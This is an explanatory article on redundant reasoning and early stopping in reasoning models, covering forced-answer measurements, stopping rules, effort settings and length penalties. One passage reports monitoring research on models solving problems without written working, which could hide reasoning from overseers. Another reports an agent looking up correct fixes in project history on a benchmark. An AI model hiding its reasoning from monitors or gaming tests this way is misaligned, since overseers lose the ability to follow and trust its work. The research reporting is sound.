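| Task | Traces in which the answer never changed | Share of tokens after the last change |
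|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 35.7% |
| Numerical answers | 19.4% | 42.6% |
| Search queries | 53.5% | 64.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 41.3% |

If the answer never changed, the model gave the same answer before any reasoning, so the whole trace came after the decision. The last column appears to leave out such traces, since its figure for choosing a tool would otherwise be close to 100%. Including them would raise the multiple-choice figure from 36% to about 73%, if both kinds of trace are equally long. By this measure, "half" is probably too low for multiple choice and far too low for choosing a tool.

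On multiple-choice and numerical problems, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences two or three times per trace. Ignoring these brief changes raised the share of tokens after the last change to 43% on multiple-choice problems and 52% on numerical ones.

The paper notes that its experiments did not cover much larger models or much longer traces, where the results may differ. Qwen3-4B's traces averaged about 1,300 tokens on the multiple-choice questions and 2,000 on the numerical ones, whereas traces for competition problems often exceed 10,000. The numerical set included only problems with single-token answers.

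### Easy and hard problems

Redundancy did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty when Datta and colleagues repeated the measurement on three harder tests: AIME problems from 2026, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields).

| Test | Accuracy | Share of tokens after the last change | Share when ignoring brief changes |
|---|---|---|---|
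| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 16.4% | 32.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.1% | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 49.9% | 67.1% |

The share of redundant tokens was lowest on the AIME, where the problems are hard but the model can usually solve them. On Humanity's Last Exam, nearly all the traces ended with a wrong answer, and about half of their tokens came after the model had settled on it. Those tokens were redundant because they failed to correct the answer, which is different from wasting tokens on confirming a correct one.

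Guan and colleagues used the answer key to measure how much reasoning came after accuracy peaked. They collected 92,448 traces from six models on 963 questions. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 9.0 percentage points between the peak and the end.

| Test | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | Tokens after the peak | Fall from peak to end |
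|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 points |

MATH500, the easiest of the four, had the most redundant reasoning and the least harm from it. The models could answer most of its problems without reasoning, so accuracy often peaked at or near the start. On the AIME, reasoning raised accuracy fivefold, but more than half of the tokens came after accuracy had peaked.

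Both averages are too high because noise inflates the peak. Suppose a trace's true accuracy is 50% throughout, and researchers estimate it from 16 answers at each of 20 places in the trace. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 73% on average, so accuracy will appear to fall by 23 percentage points although it hasn't changed. On average, about half of the trace will also come after this apparent peak. The error is largest when accuracy is near 50% and disappears when the model is always right or always wrong, so it may explain part of the large fall on GPQA.

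Guan and colleagues checked how much the number of answers matters. With only four answers at each point, the average fall was 11.1 points and 74.7% of tokens came after the peak. The average falls with 4, 8, 12 and 16 answers closely fit the formula 7.0 + 8.2/√*n*, where *n* is the number of answers. This suggests that a fall of about 7 points would remain with unlimited answers. Not all of that would be avoidable harm, because even a curve that drifts up and down with no overall trend has a peak above its end. Finding the peak also requires the answer key.

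Models can also use many tokens on problems they rarely solve. *OckBench* (2025), a test of token efficiency, compared nine reasoning settings of OpenAI models. Token use generally rose with difficulty, but on the hardest problems it was highly variable and often large. *OckBench* calls this a direct form of overthinking. However, the long traces may make the few successes on these problems possible.

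### Checking or repetition

Reasoning that leaves an answer unchanged may still have been worth doing, because a model can't know in advance which of its checks will correct an error. Datta and colleagues accordingly describe the tokens after the last change as an upper bound on what an ideal stopping rule could save. To tell checking from repetition, researchers would have to change the trace or run it again. They could do this in at least three ways:

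- Continue many times from the point where the answer settles. If the continuations are right more often than answers forced at that point, the later reasoning corrects errors.
- Put an error into the trace and see whether the model finds it. Repetition would carry the error forward.
- Delete the later stretch, or replace it with an equally long restatement, and let the model finish. If accuracy doesn't fall, the content of that stretch was unnecessary.

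The planted wrong answers described earlier are a test of the second kind. Zhou and colleagues found that a small DeepSeek model nearly always recovered from them if it could continue, so its later reasoning could repair errors. But the planted sentence was worded as a correction of an earlier mistake, which may have prompted the model to recheck. An ordinary calculation error has no such wording around it and may be harder to notice.

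Some evidence suggests that the extra reasoning is repetition. Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from Qwen3-4B's internal state, whether its current answer would match its final one. Stopping when the classifier was confident enough saved about 500 tokens per problem on the multiple-choice and numerical tasks and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Checking therefore corrected few errors in those tokens, and the classifier could detect that they were mostly unnecessary while the model was still reasoning.

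### What token counts leave out

Models also do computation that they don't write out as tokens. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes recent findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how well overseers can follow what models are doing. One test measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

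A model that answers correctly when forced to respond before writing any reasoning may still have solved the problem through internal computation. A model also does a fresh round of computation for every token it writes, so even a repetitive sentence could help it reach an answer. Deleting a sentence and checking whether the answer changes is a better way to test whether it helped than reading it.

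Users usually pay for reasoning by the token, whether or not it was useful. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the listed prices of eight models with what they cost in practice. In the first version, which covered nine tasks, the model with the lower listed price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons, and leaving out the cost of reasoning tokens reduced the number of these reversals by 70%. In a later version with 12 tasks, reversals occurred in about a third of 336 comparisons.

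They report that one model may use ten times as many reasoning tokens as another on the same query. The gap is larger in their own example, the AIME lottery problem with the answer 116, on which Dynamic Rollout Editing also cut a long tail of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved it with 461 reasoning tokens and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with 11,749. Gemini's answer cost about 2.5 times as much, even though its price per token was much lower.

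The length of a model's reasoning on the same problem can also vary widely between runs. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 AIME problems. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The largest gap was 9.7 times, for GPT-5 Mini.

None of these differences shows redundancy by itself. A model that writes more may also be right more often, and *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that the price study analysed cost separately from quality and ran each model at only one reasoning setting. For example, GPT-5.2 ran at high effort, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ran without extended reasoning. Both models compared on the lottery problem were right, and GPT-5.2's short trace proves that a short solution exists, but Gemini may have needed more steps to find it. Repeated runs of one model give better evidence if the short runs are right as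 often as the long ones. Even then, a short run may have found a good method by luck.

### The present answer and the eventual answer

Redundant reasoning wastes tokens, and harmful overthinking also turns right answers wrong. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (November 2026), Zhou and colleagues argue that two common ways of detecting harmful overthinking can mislead. One is to predict whether a trace will end with the right answer. They illustrate the problem with two traces that each have a 50% chance of doing so.

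| | Chance that the present answer is right | Chance that the eventual answer is right | Effect of stopping 100 such traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trace | 75% | 50% | 25 more right answers |
| Second trace | 25% | 50% | 25 fewer right answers |

Only the first trace should stop. A perfect forecast of the final result would be 50% for both traces, so it can't be used to decide which one to stop. That decision depends on the difference between the two chances.

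Watching the forecast over time doesn't help either. Write π for the chance that the present answer is right and Φ for the chance that the eventual one will be. An exact Φ already takes into account everything that further reasoning might do to the answer, including spoiling it. Its expected value at the next step is therefore equal to its present value:

E[Φₜ₊₁ | the trace so far] = Φₜ.

Reasoning can therefore do harm even when the forecast Φ is steady. In the first trace, Φ could stay at 50% until the model answers, while π gradually falls from 75%. Stopping raises accuracy by π − Φ, which is how much π is expected to fall over the rest of the trace.

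If tokens have a cost, continuing must also gain enough accuracy to justify them, as in the earlier example of the 548-token check.

### How often continuing loses a right answer

To measure harm directly, Zhou and colleagues found 379 points in the MATH500 traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model where the model gave the correct answer when forced to answer. They chose each point without looking at how its trace ended, then ran four new continuations from it.

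Continuing to reason lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points, and at least two lost it at only 13. Similarly, in a separate set of 2,936 traces, 100 (3.4%) reached a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one. This rate was between about 2% and 4% across the other models and tests.

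The ten most affected problems accounted for 40% of the traces that lost a correct answer. Of the 379 points, 12 came from traces that had originally ended wrong. New continuations from those 12 kept the correct answer only 48% of the time, compared with 98% for the other points. A model that has abandoned a correct answer once is therefore more likely to abandon it again when it continues from the same point.

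The experiment chose only points in the reasoning where the answer was already right, so continuing could only preserve or lose it. It left out the points where the answer was wrong and continuing could correct it. A model without an answer key can't separate the two groups, so the average loss of 3.6 points doesn't show that it would do better to stop.

The other misleading method is to plot accuracy among the traces still running at each budget. This average can fall when correct traces finish and drop out, as in the earlier four-trace example. Zhou and colleagues split the change between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens into two parts. They used MATH500 problems of medium and high difficulty for the smaller model and of high difficulty for the larger one.

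| Model | Change among traces still running | From changes in their answers | From other traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | −8.3 points | +8.5 points | −16.8 points |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | −4.4 points | +20.0 points | −24.4 points |

The curves fall even though further reasoning improved the answers. Four more models showed the same pattern wherever their curves fell. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the estimated effect of changes in the answers was still +7.9 points, but the confidence interval included a small decline.

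These results also limit how much accuracy early stopping could add. Using the answer key to stop each trace at its best measured point raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger. Guan and colleagues' estimate for MATH500 is similar, a fall of 1.8 points from peak to end. They found much larger falls on science and programming questions, but these are harder to judge because Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Generating new continuations from correct answers on those questions would show how much of the fall is real.

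### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning may hurt accuracy more often on questions that invite a particular mistake. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looked for "inverse scaling", in which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. It counted a change in accuracy as a trend only if the change was more than two points and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

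On standard arithmetic tests, models kept their high accuracy as reasoning got longer. They also showed little inverse scaling on tasks from an earlier competition to find problems that larger models do worse on. The researchers therefore built five main tasks to trigger the effect, and added 15 tasks related to AI safety. Their work shows that longer reasoning can make a model worse, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, since they designed the main tasks to find failures.

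One such condition is irrelevant material in the question. In the ages problem, this might be the ages of three relatives that have no bearing on Darrell's or Allen's. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sampled five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. Without distracting material, longer answers were less accurate on BBQ, a test of social bias, and on a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, but more accurate on questions that combine several facts and on simulated customer-service tasks. When the researchers added distracting material that looked relevant, longer answers were less accurate on every test and for every model. The added material also made the answers longer.

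Comparing answers to the same question controls for question difficulty, which distorts many comparisons of length and accuracy. But it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A model that follows a distractor early may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. Making the model answer at different points in those traces would show whether it first had the right answer and then changed it.

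Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, instead compared models that had learned to write at different lengths. They trained three base models many times, varying how and how strongly the training encouraged brevity and keeping most other settings the same. In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME, where the best version trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained without one scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

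The pattern also appeared on programming problems, but it was not universal. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version with no length penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized version. Truncation may have contributed to the fall for Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged over 12,000 tokens, close to the training limit of about 16,000. Each version had also learned different habits, so we can't tell from the best average length when any one trace should stop.

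Longer reasoning still had a benefit that average accuracy hides. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. This measure kept improving with length even where average accuracy had stopped rising or begun to fall. An invented example with two problems shows how that can happen:

| | Problem 1: right answers | Problem 2: right answers | Average accuracy | Problems where the most common answer is right |
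|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 90% | 30%, with 50% giving the same wrong answer | 60% | 1 of 2 |
| Longer reasoning | 60% | 45%, with the rest giving many different wrong answers | 52.5% | 2 of 2 |

With longer reasoning, the right answer becomes the most common one on more problems, but more of the individual attempts are wrong. In this example, shorter reasoning would therefore be better for a user who takes a single answer, and longer reasoning would be better for one who samples many answers and takes a majority vote.

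## What happens when reasoning is cut short at the time of use

Developers and users who want shorter reasoning don't have to retrain the model. They can limit it while it runs, in three ways:

- A hard cap truncates the response, so the user may get no answer.
- A cap with a forced answer ends the reasoning at a set point but still produces an answer.
- A stopping rule watches the reasoning and ends it when the answer looks settled, so the stopping point varies from problem to problem.

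On the ages trace, a hard cap of 256 tokens would give no answer, and forcing an answer at that point would give 112, which is wrong. Stopping after three matching answers would give the correct answer, 109, but only 36 tokens before the model finished by itself.

### Right, wrong or unfinished

When a model's reasoning is capped, its measured performance depends on how researchers count the responses that never reached an answer. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) use a method from survival analysis in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* to keep these responses as a separate outcome.

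They illustrate the three outcomes with a problem that asks for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. In one attempt, Qwen3-8B answered 97 after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made a division error, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the cap of 4,096 tokens.

The researchers ran ten models ten times on each of 1,387 problems from the MATH set, with the same cap. They switched off the models' separate reasoning mode but told the models to work step by step. The percentages below come from their counts for three of the models.

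| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Right among finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |

Qwen3.5 9B scores the same as Gemma 4 31B when only finished responses are counted. If unfinished responses count as failures, it scores nine points lower than Gemma and about the same as Qwen3 14B.

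Forcing answers could help Qwen3.5 9B far more than Qwen3 14B. If every unfinished response ended in a correct forced answer, Qwen3.5 9B would reach 97.9% and Qwen3 14B would reach 88.3%. The experiment did not force answers, so it doesn't show how much of these gains is achievable.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) almost drew a false conclusion because of unfinished responses. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Without its reasoning mode, the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled responses, depending on the accompanying instructions. With reasoning and a limit of 1,024 tokens, it did so in 45% to 95%, so reasoning seemed to prevent many wrong commitments.

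However, 35 of the responses with reasoning contained no recommendation, and the token limit had cut off 31 of those. The measure counted only recommendations to walk, so responses without an answer were scored as if they had avoided the error. When Jo repeated the runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, none were cut off, and the rate returned to 85% to 100%. Reasoning may still have helped slightly, since nine of the ten correct recommendations in the final data came from runs with reasoning.

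### When the reasoning leaves no room for the answer

Even easy problems can exhaust a budget that covers both the reasoning and the answer. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Delivery Under a Shared Token Budget*, gave two models 100 GSM8K problems and a total of 2,048 tokens per problem. They compared a hard cap with two policies that stopped generation as soon as the model wrote a number in an answer box. One of these policies also forced an answer if no boxed number had appeared by token 1,984.

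To force the answer, the software closed the reasoning and wrote "Final answer:" followed by the opening of a box. This took nine tokens and left 55 for the model. All 64 counted towards the 2,048-token budget.

| Model | Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Hard cap | 83 | 3 | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Stop at first boxed number | 82 | 4 | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | The same, plus forced answer | 90 | 10 | 0 |
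| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard cap | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Stop at first boxed number | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | The same, plus forced answer | 87 | 13 | 0 |

Forcing an answer turned 8 of Qwen's 14 missing answers into right ones and 6 into wrong ones. Its accuracy rose by 8 points, but its wrong answers also rose from 4 to 10. For the DeepSeek model, 7 missing answers became right and 5 became wrong, which raised accuracy by 7 points and wrong answers from 8 to 13. Users see a forced answer as a number in the usual box, with nothing to show that the model hadn't finished working it out.

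Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Forcing Qwen to answer produces 8 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does less than 1.33 times as much harm as a right one does good. That is probably true for a school exercise. But a user who would otherwise rerun the problem or ask someone else may be better off with no answer.

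When an unfinished response had no boxed answer, taking its last number as the answer recovered only one extra right answer for each model. Most of the gain therefore didn't come from answers that the models had already written outside a box. In a repeat of the experiment with a different random seed, forcing raised accuracy by 7 points for Qwen and 10 for the DeepSeek model.

Stopping at the first boxed number addresses a different problem, which is that models keep reasoning after they have an answer. It reduced the DeepSeek model's tokens by 14% and Qwen's by 2%, but it left Qwen with one wrong answer that the model would have corrected later.

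### Rules that stop when the answer looks settled

A stopping rule needs some sign that the model is ready to answer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys such rules and tests ten of them on five models and eight sets of problems. Some of the rules use the model's internal state. Others use the probabilities it assigns to its next words, or have it give provisional answers and check whether they agree.

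For each problem, the researchers recorded one complete trace of up to 32,000 tokens and tested every rule on it, so differences between traces could not affect the comparison. They counted all the tokens each rule caused the model to generate, including provisional answers. These answers are short in mathematics, but in coding, a program averages about 600 tokens, and its opening lines are often only imports and function names. The researchers therefore left rules that need complete provisional answers out of the main coding comparison.

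The table shows average accuracy on mathematics, science and general academic questions for two of the models and five of the rules.

| Method | What it relies on | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | – | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Full reasoning | – | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Statistical Early Exit | Uncertainty in the model's output | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| PUMA | Repetitive steps and stable provisional answers | 79.9% | 65.1% |
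| DEER | Confidence in provisional answers | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| CoDE-Stop | How that confidence changes | 60.1% | 53.2% |
| TERMINATOR | A trained predictor that reads the internal state | 45.0% | 57.2% |
| Oracle | The answer key | 89.4% | 86.5% |

Statistical Early Exit kept the accuracy of full reasoning because it saved hardly any tokens. Rules that saved more tokens often lost a lot of accuracy. For most rules on these two models, the most common failure was premature commitment, in which the software stopped the model before a reliable answer was available.

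The oracle picks the smallest of several fixed budgets at which the forced answer was correct. No real rule could do this, because it requires the answer key. Like other measures that need only one correct forced answer, the oracle also benefits from lucky guesses. One of the two factual tests consists of yes-or-no questions, so the oracle's gain on that test, from 54.0% to 73.0% for one DeepSeek model, is weak evidence of how much a better rule could achieve.

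On those factual tests, stopping partway could be worse than not reasoning at all. Qwen3.5-4B scored 56.9% with full reasoning and 52.4% with none, but only 46.5% with DEER, which stops reasoning early. After early stops, it also appeared to keep reasoning in its answer nearly half the time, whereas gpt-oss-20b almost never did.

The audit also gives some evidence of how much harmful overthinking occurs outside mathematics. The researchers stopped traces at random points, sampled eight answers at each and measured how far accuracy dropped from earlier points to later ones. After they subtracted the drops expected from random variation, an average drop of 1.2 percentage points remained. The largest remaining drop was 3.6 points, for gpt-oss-20b on a factual test. Some reasoning does spoil right answers, but preventing this would improve accuracy only slightly on average.

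### Learned rules and fixed caps

A stopping rule can look better than it is when compared only with full reasoning, because forcing an answer at one fixed point also saves tokens. Dong and colleagues compared such a fixed cap with a learned rule in 15 combinations of model and test. On average, the fixed cap saved 20.5% of tokens and the learned rule saved 22.7%.

Under the learned rule, the model gives a provisional answer at up to 14 points in its reasoning. At each point, a small classifier estimates whether stopping there would produce a wrong answer to a question that full reasoning would get right. Its inputs are the length of the reasoning so far, the model's confidence in the answer, whether the answer matches earlier ones, and how often words such as "wait" appear in the trace.

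The researchers required both policies to lose no more than 5% of all questions in this way. They tested each candidate policy on held-out questions and accepted it only if a policy that exceeded the limit would be unlikely to lose so few. This test is strict when there are few questions. With 99 questions, a candidate can lose at most one.

The results for Qwen3-32B show that the better policy depends on the test. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

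| Test | Tokens, full reasoning | Accuracy, full reasoning | Saved by fixed cap | Saved by learned rule | Accuracy, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 932 | 96.8% | 33.6% | 50.6% | 93.9% |
| MATH500 | 3,575 | 93.8% | 18.3% | 28.7% | 91.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2,106 | 82.3% | 33.4% | 19.2% | 79.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4,943 | 63.0% | 4.7% | 19.2% | 62.3% |

For the two Qwen models tested on GPQA Diamond, one in ten correct answers settled only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. A fixed cap has to be long enough for those answers, so it saves few tokens on the other questions, where the learned rule can stop early.

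The fixed cap does better than the learned rule on MMLU-Pro because it cuts every long trace, including the many that would have ended in a wrong answer anyway. Cutting those traces doesn't reduce accuracy. The learned rule tends to let them continue because the model's answers in them look unsettled.

Simpler stopping rules rely on a single signal, such as the model's confidence or the agreement between successive answers. Even with the best of four such signals, these rules saved less than the fixed cap in 13 of the 15 combinations. A model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer that it would later correct, so a rule based on confidence alone has to stop very conservatively to stay within the 5% limit.

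Frequent checks add little computation only if the system can reuse the reasoning it has already processed. If a service charges for resending the whole trace at each check, the cost quickly exceeds the savings. In the four cases where the learned rule led on mathematics with Qwen3 models, its lead disappeared once each resent token cost 3% to 8% as much as a generated one.

A rule may also be safe on one kind of problem and unsafe on another. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a policy on one test and used it on another, it exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs.

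### Training the act of stopping

Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, avoid checks at the time of use by training the model to end its own reasoning. They adjust the probability of the special token that closes the reasoning and try to leave everything else about the model unchanged. The method works as follows:

1. Sample complete traces from the model. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers used 1,000 traces from 50 mathematics problems.
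2. Force a short answer at up to 40 places in each trace and once more at its end.
3. Label a place "stop" if its answer and every later answer agree with the last one. Label all earlier places "continue".
4. Train the model to make the closing token more likely at the "stop" places and less likely at the "continue" places.
5. Everywhere else, penalize the model for departing from its original predictions.

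If *p* is the probability of the closing token and *y* is 1 for "stop" and 0 for "continue", each labelled place adds the following to the loss:

−[*w* *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

In the main version, *w* is 0.1, so missing a chance to stop carries a tenth of the penalty of an equally confident decision to stop too soon.

The method applies the label "stop" only once the answer is stable, because the model may abandon its first correct answer. In one trace, the model reached the right answer, 107, after 1,235 tokens, changed it to 106 and later returned to 107 for good. The method labels this trace "stop" only from token 1,573 onwards. It doesn't use an answer key to assign labels, so it also teaches the model to stop once it has settled on a wrong answer. In those cases, the answer stayed wrong through the end of the recorded trace.

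Without the penalty for other changes, the model repeated the closing token or gave no final answer, and accuracy fell to 0.03%.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B before and after this training. Each response was limited to 16,384 tokens, and the model was forced to answer if it reached the limit. OlympiadBench and AMC are sets of competition problems, and Minerva is another test set.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
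|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.1% | 94.5% | 2,053 | 1,167 |
| MATH500 | 95.2% | 94.7% | 4,829 | 2,904 |
| AMC | 93.4% | 90.8% | 7,617 | 4,903 |
| OlympiadBench | 66.6% | 70.4% | 9,024 | 5,750 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6% | 55.9% | 8,565 | 7,433 |
| Minerva | 48.2% | 44.5% | 6,536 | 3,327 |

The model shortened its reasoning by 43% on GSM8K but by only 13% on GPQA Diamond, so it did not simply learn to stop early on every problem. But on Minerva it cut half its tokens and lost 3.7 points, which suggests that it sometimes stopped too soon on problems unlike those it had trained on. The gain on OlympiadBench may be partly due to the limit, since a model that reasons for less time reaches it less often.

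On MATH500, whether accuracy rose or fell depended on the scoring method. It fell by half a point with forced answers, but rose by half a point, from 93.9% to 94.4%, when Brown and colleagues counted unfinished responses as wrong, because the trained model finished more often.

Training the model to stop worked much better than a lower cap. With a cap of 4,096 tokens and forced answers, the original model averaged 3,115 tokens and scored 87.7% on MATH500. The trained model averaged 2,904 tokens and scored 94.7%. A cap shortens only the longest traces, where the model is often still working on a hard problem, while training can also shorten the others.

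Settle also worked better than training a model to reproduce the same traces cut at the first stable answer. That model scored 87.5% with 2,345 tokens, while a version of Settle with a stronger push to stop scored 93.6% with 2,355.

Generating fewer tokens did not always reduce the running time proportionally. When the system handled 32 problems at a time, the trained model finished a set of 100 problems only 7% sooner than the original.

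### Effort settings

Most users of commercial models control reasoning through a setting such as low, medium or high effort. These settings have similar names across products but work differently. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions, while Qwen3 enforces its budget by interrupting the reasoning. The developers of DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Inkling penalized length during training. None of these methods guarantees that a higher setting will solve every problem a lower one does.

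The researchers tested this by running eight models at several settings on AIME problems, GPQA Diamond and two agent tests, in which a model carries out a task through many steps and commands. They ran each AIME problem ten times per setting and each GPQA Diamond question four times, but each agent task only once.

Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on the science questions, it gained 21 and lost 5, for a net gain of 16. A question counted as lost if all four attempts failed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained five tasks and lost eight when it went from high to extra-high effort, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models lost at least one task on this test between their lowest and highest settings.

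These losses don't show that more reasoning made the models worse at those tasks. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each of 89 tasks at both settings, it would lose about 14 tasks and gain about 14 from one run to the next by chance. Sun and colleagues ran a further test four times, found that such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict, and describe them as observed reversals rather than systematic declines.

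The evidence of wasted spending is stronger. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Part of the increase came from longer reasoning, but the agent also took more steps (28.4 instead of 14.7) and processed its growing history at each one.

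Turning reasoning off sometimes raised costs. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

Some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from the model looking up answers. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history could contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

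Other tests also give mixed results. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that higher effort did not always raise Kimi K3's success rate on four agent tests. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis for large companies, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort. Some other models' scores fell above medium effort, but by less than two points, which is within the margin of error.

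*Argo-Bench* suggests that one of those small drops may involve another cap, the context window, which is the most text a model can handle at once. Longer reasoning fills the window sooner, and all 65 runs that filled it came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which had a shorter window than the other models.

Models can fail at high effort even when they don't run out of space. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 logic problems of increasing length. The model remained nearly perfect at medium and high effort at lengths where it had begun to fail at low effort. On problems twice as long, it solved 94% at high effort in their original form but only 65% in an equivalent form, although no response was cut off.

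Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and trying again at the highest only if a check shows the answer is wrong. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% compared with always using the highest setting, and cut the cost by 17%. The method could not have lowered the success rate in this comparison, because it kept every low-effort success and used the recorded high-effort result for the rest. It depends on a reliable check, such as a set of software tests. When the models instead chose an effort level from the task description, they did not consistently do better than a random choice.

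## Why training a model to use few tokens can teach it to answer too soon

A length penalty lowers the reward as a response gets longer, and a model trained with one may answer early even when it has plenty of tokens left. Because the penalty acts during training, it is harder to undo than a cap on reasoning, which users can lift whenever they want a longer attempt.

This is the premature commitment that Qu and colleagues warned about. Exploring a complex problem brings no reward until it leads to a correct answer, although even a failed attempt can show the model which steps to avoid. A reward for succeeding in the fewest tokens penalizes exploration from the start, so it is a poor guide on problems where exploration takes a long time to help.

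### When a guess earns more than a solution

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. On a hard problem, a model is right 5% of the time if it guesses at once. Its accuracy stays at 5% for the first 6,000 tokens of reasoning, then rises to 60% at 10,000. On an easy problem, the model is right 95% of the time after 500 tokens. Training subtracts 0.06 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens.

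| Policy | Accuracy | Charge for tokens | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, guess at once | 5% | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Hard problem, stop at 6,000 tokens | 5% | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Hard problem, full attempt | 60% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Easy problem, 500 tokens | 95% | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Guessing gets the highest reward on the hard problem, even though the full attempt is right 12 times as often. If the budget allows 10,000 tokens, guessing is premature commitment. This would be hard to notice from results on the easy problem, because the penalty there lowers the reward by only 0.03.

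The full attempt and the guess have the same expected reward when 0.60 − 10*p* = 0.05, where *p* is the penalty per 1,000 tokens, so the break-even penalty is 0.055. Above that, guessing is rational. At 0.06, a correct answer is worth about 16,700 tokens, but full attempts use about 18,200 tokens for each extra correct answer. Researchers usually choose the penalty by trying several values and comparing average length and accuracy, so it need not reflect what an answer to a hard problem is worth to anyone.

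Training can also teach the model to guess when the token penalty is well below 0.055. At 0.03, the full 10,000-token attempt earns 0.30 and the guess earns 0.05. But suppose all the model's current attempts end before 6,000 tokens. Among those attempts, shorter ones always earn more on average, so each update favours stopping a little earlier. The model may never produce the full attempt, which would have earned the most.

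Much depends on which answers the length penalty applies to. If it applies only to correct answers, wrong answers earn zero whatever their length, so the model gains nothing by failing quickly. A correct answer after 10,000 tokens earns 0.4, and the full attempt, which succeeds 60% of the time, earns an average of 0.24. The full attempt then earns more than guessing at any penalty up to about 0.092 per 1,000 tokens.

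### A length penalty on DeepScaleR

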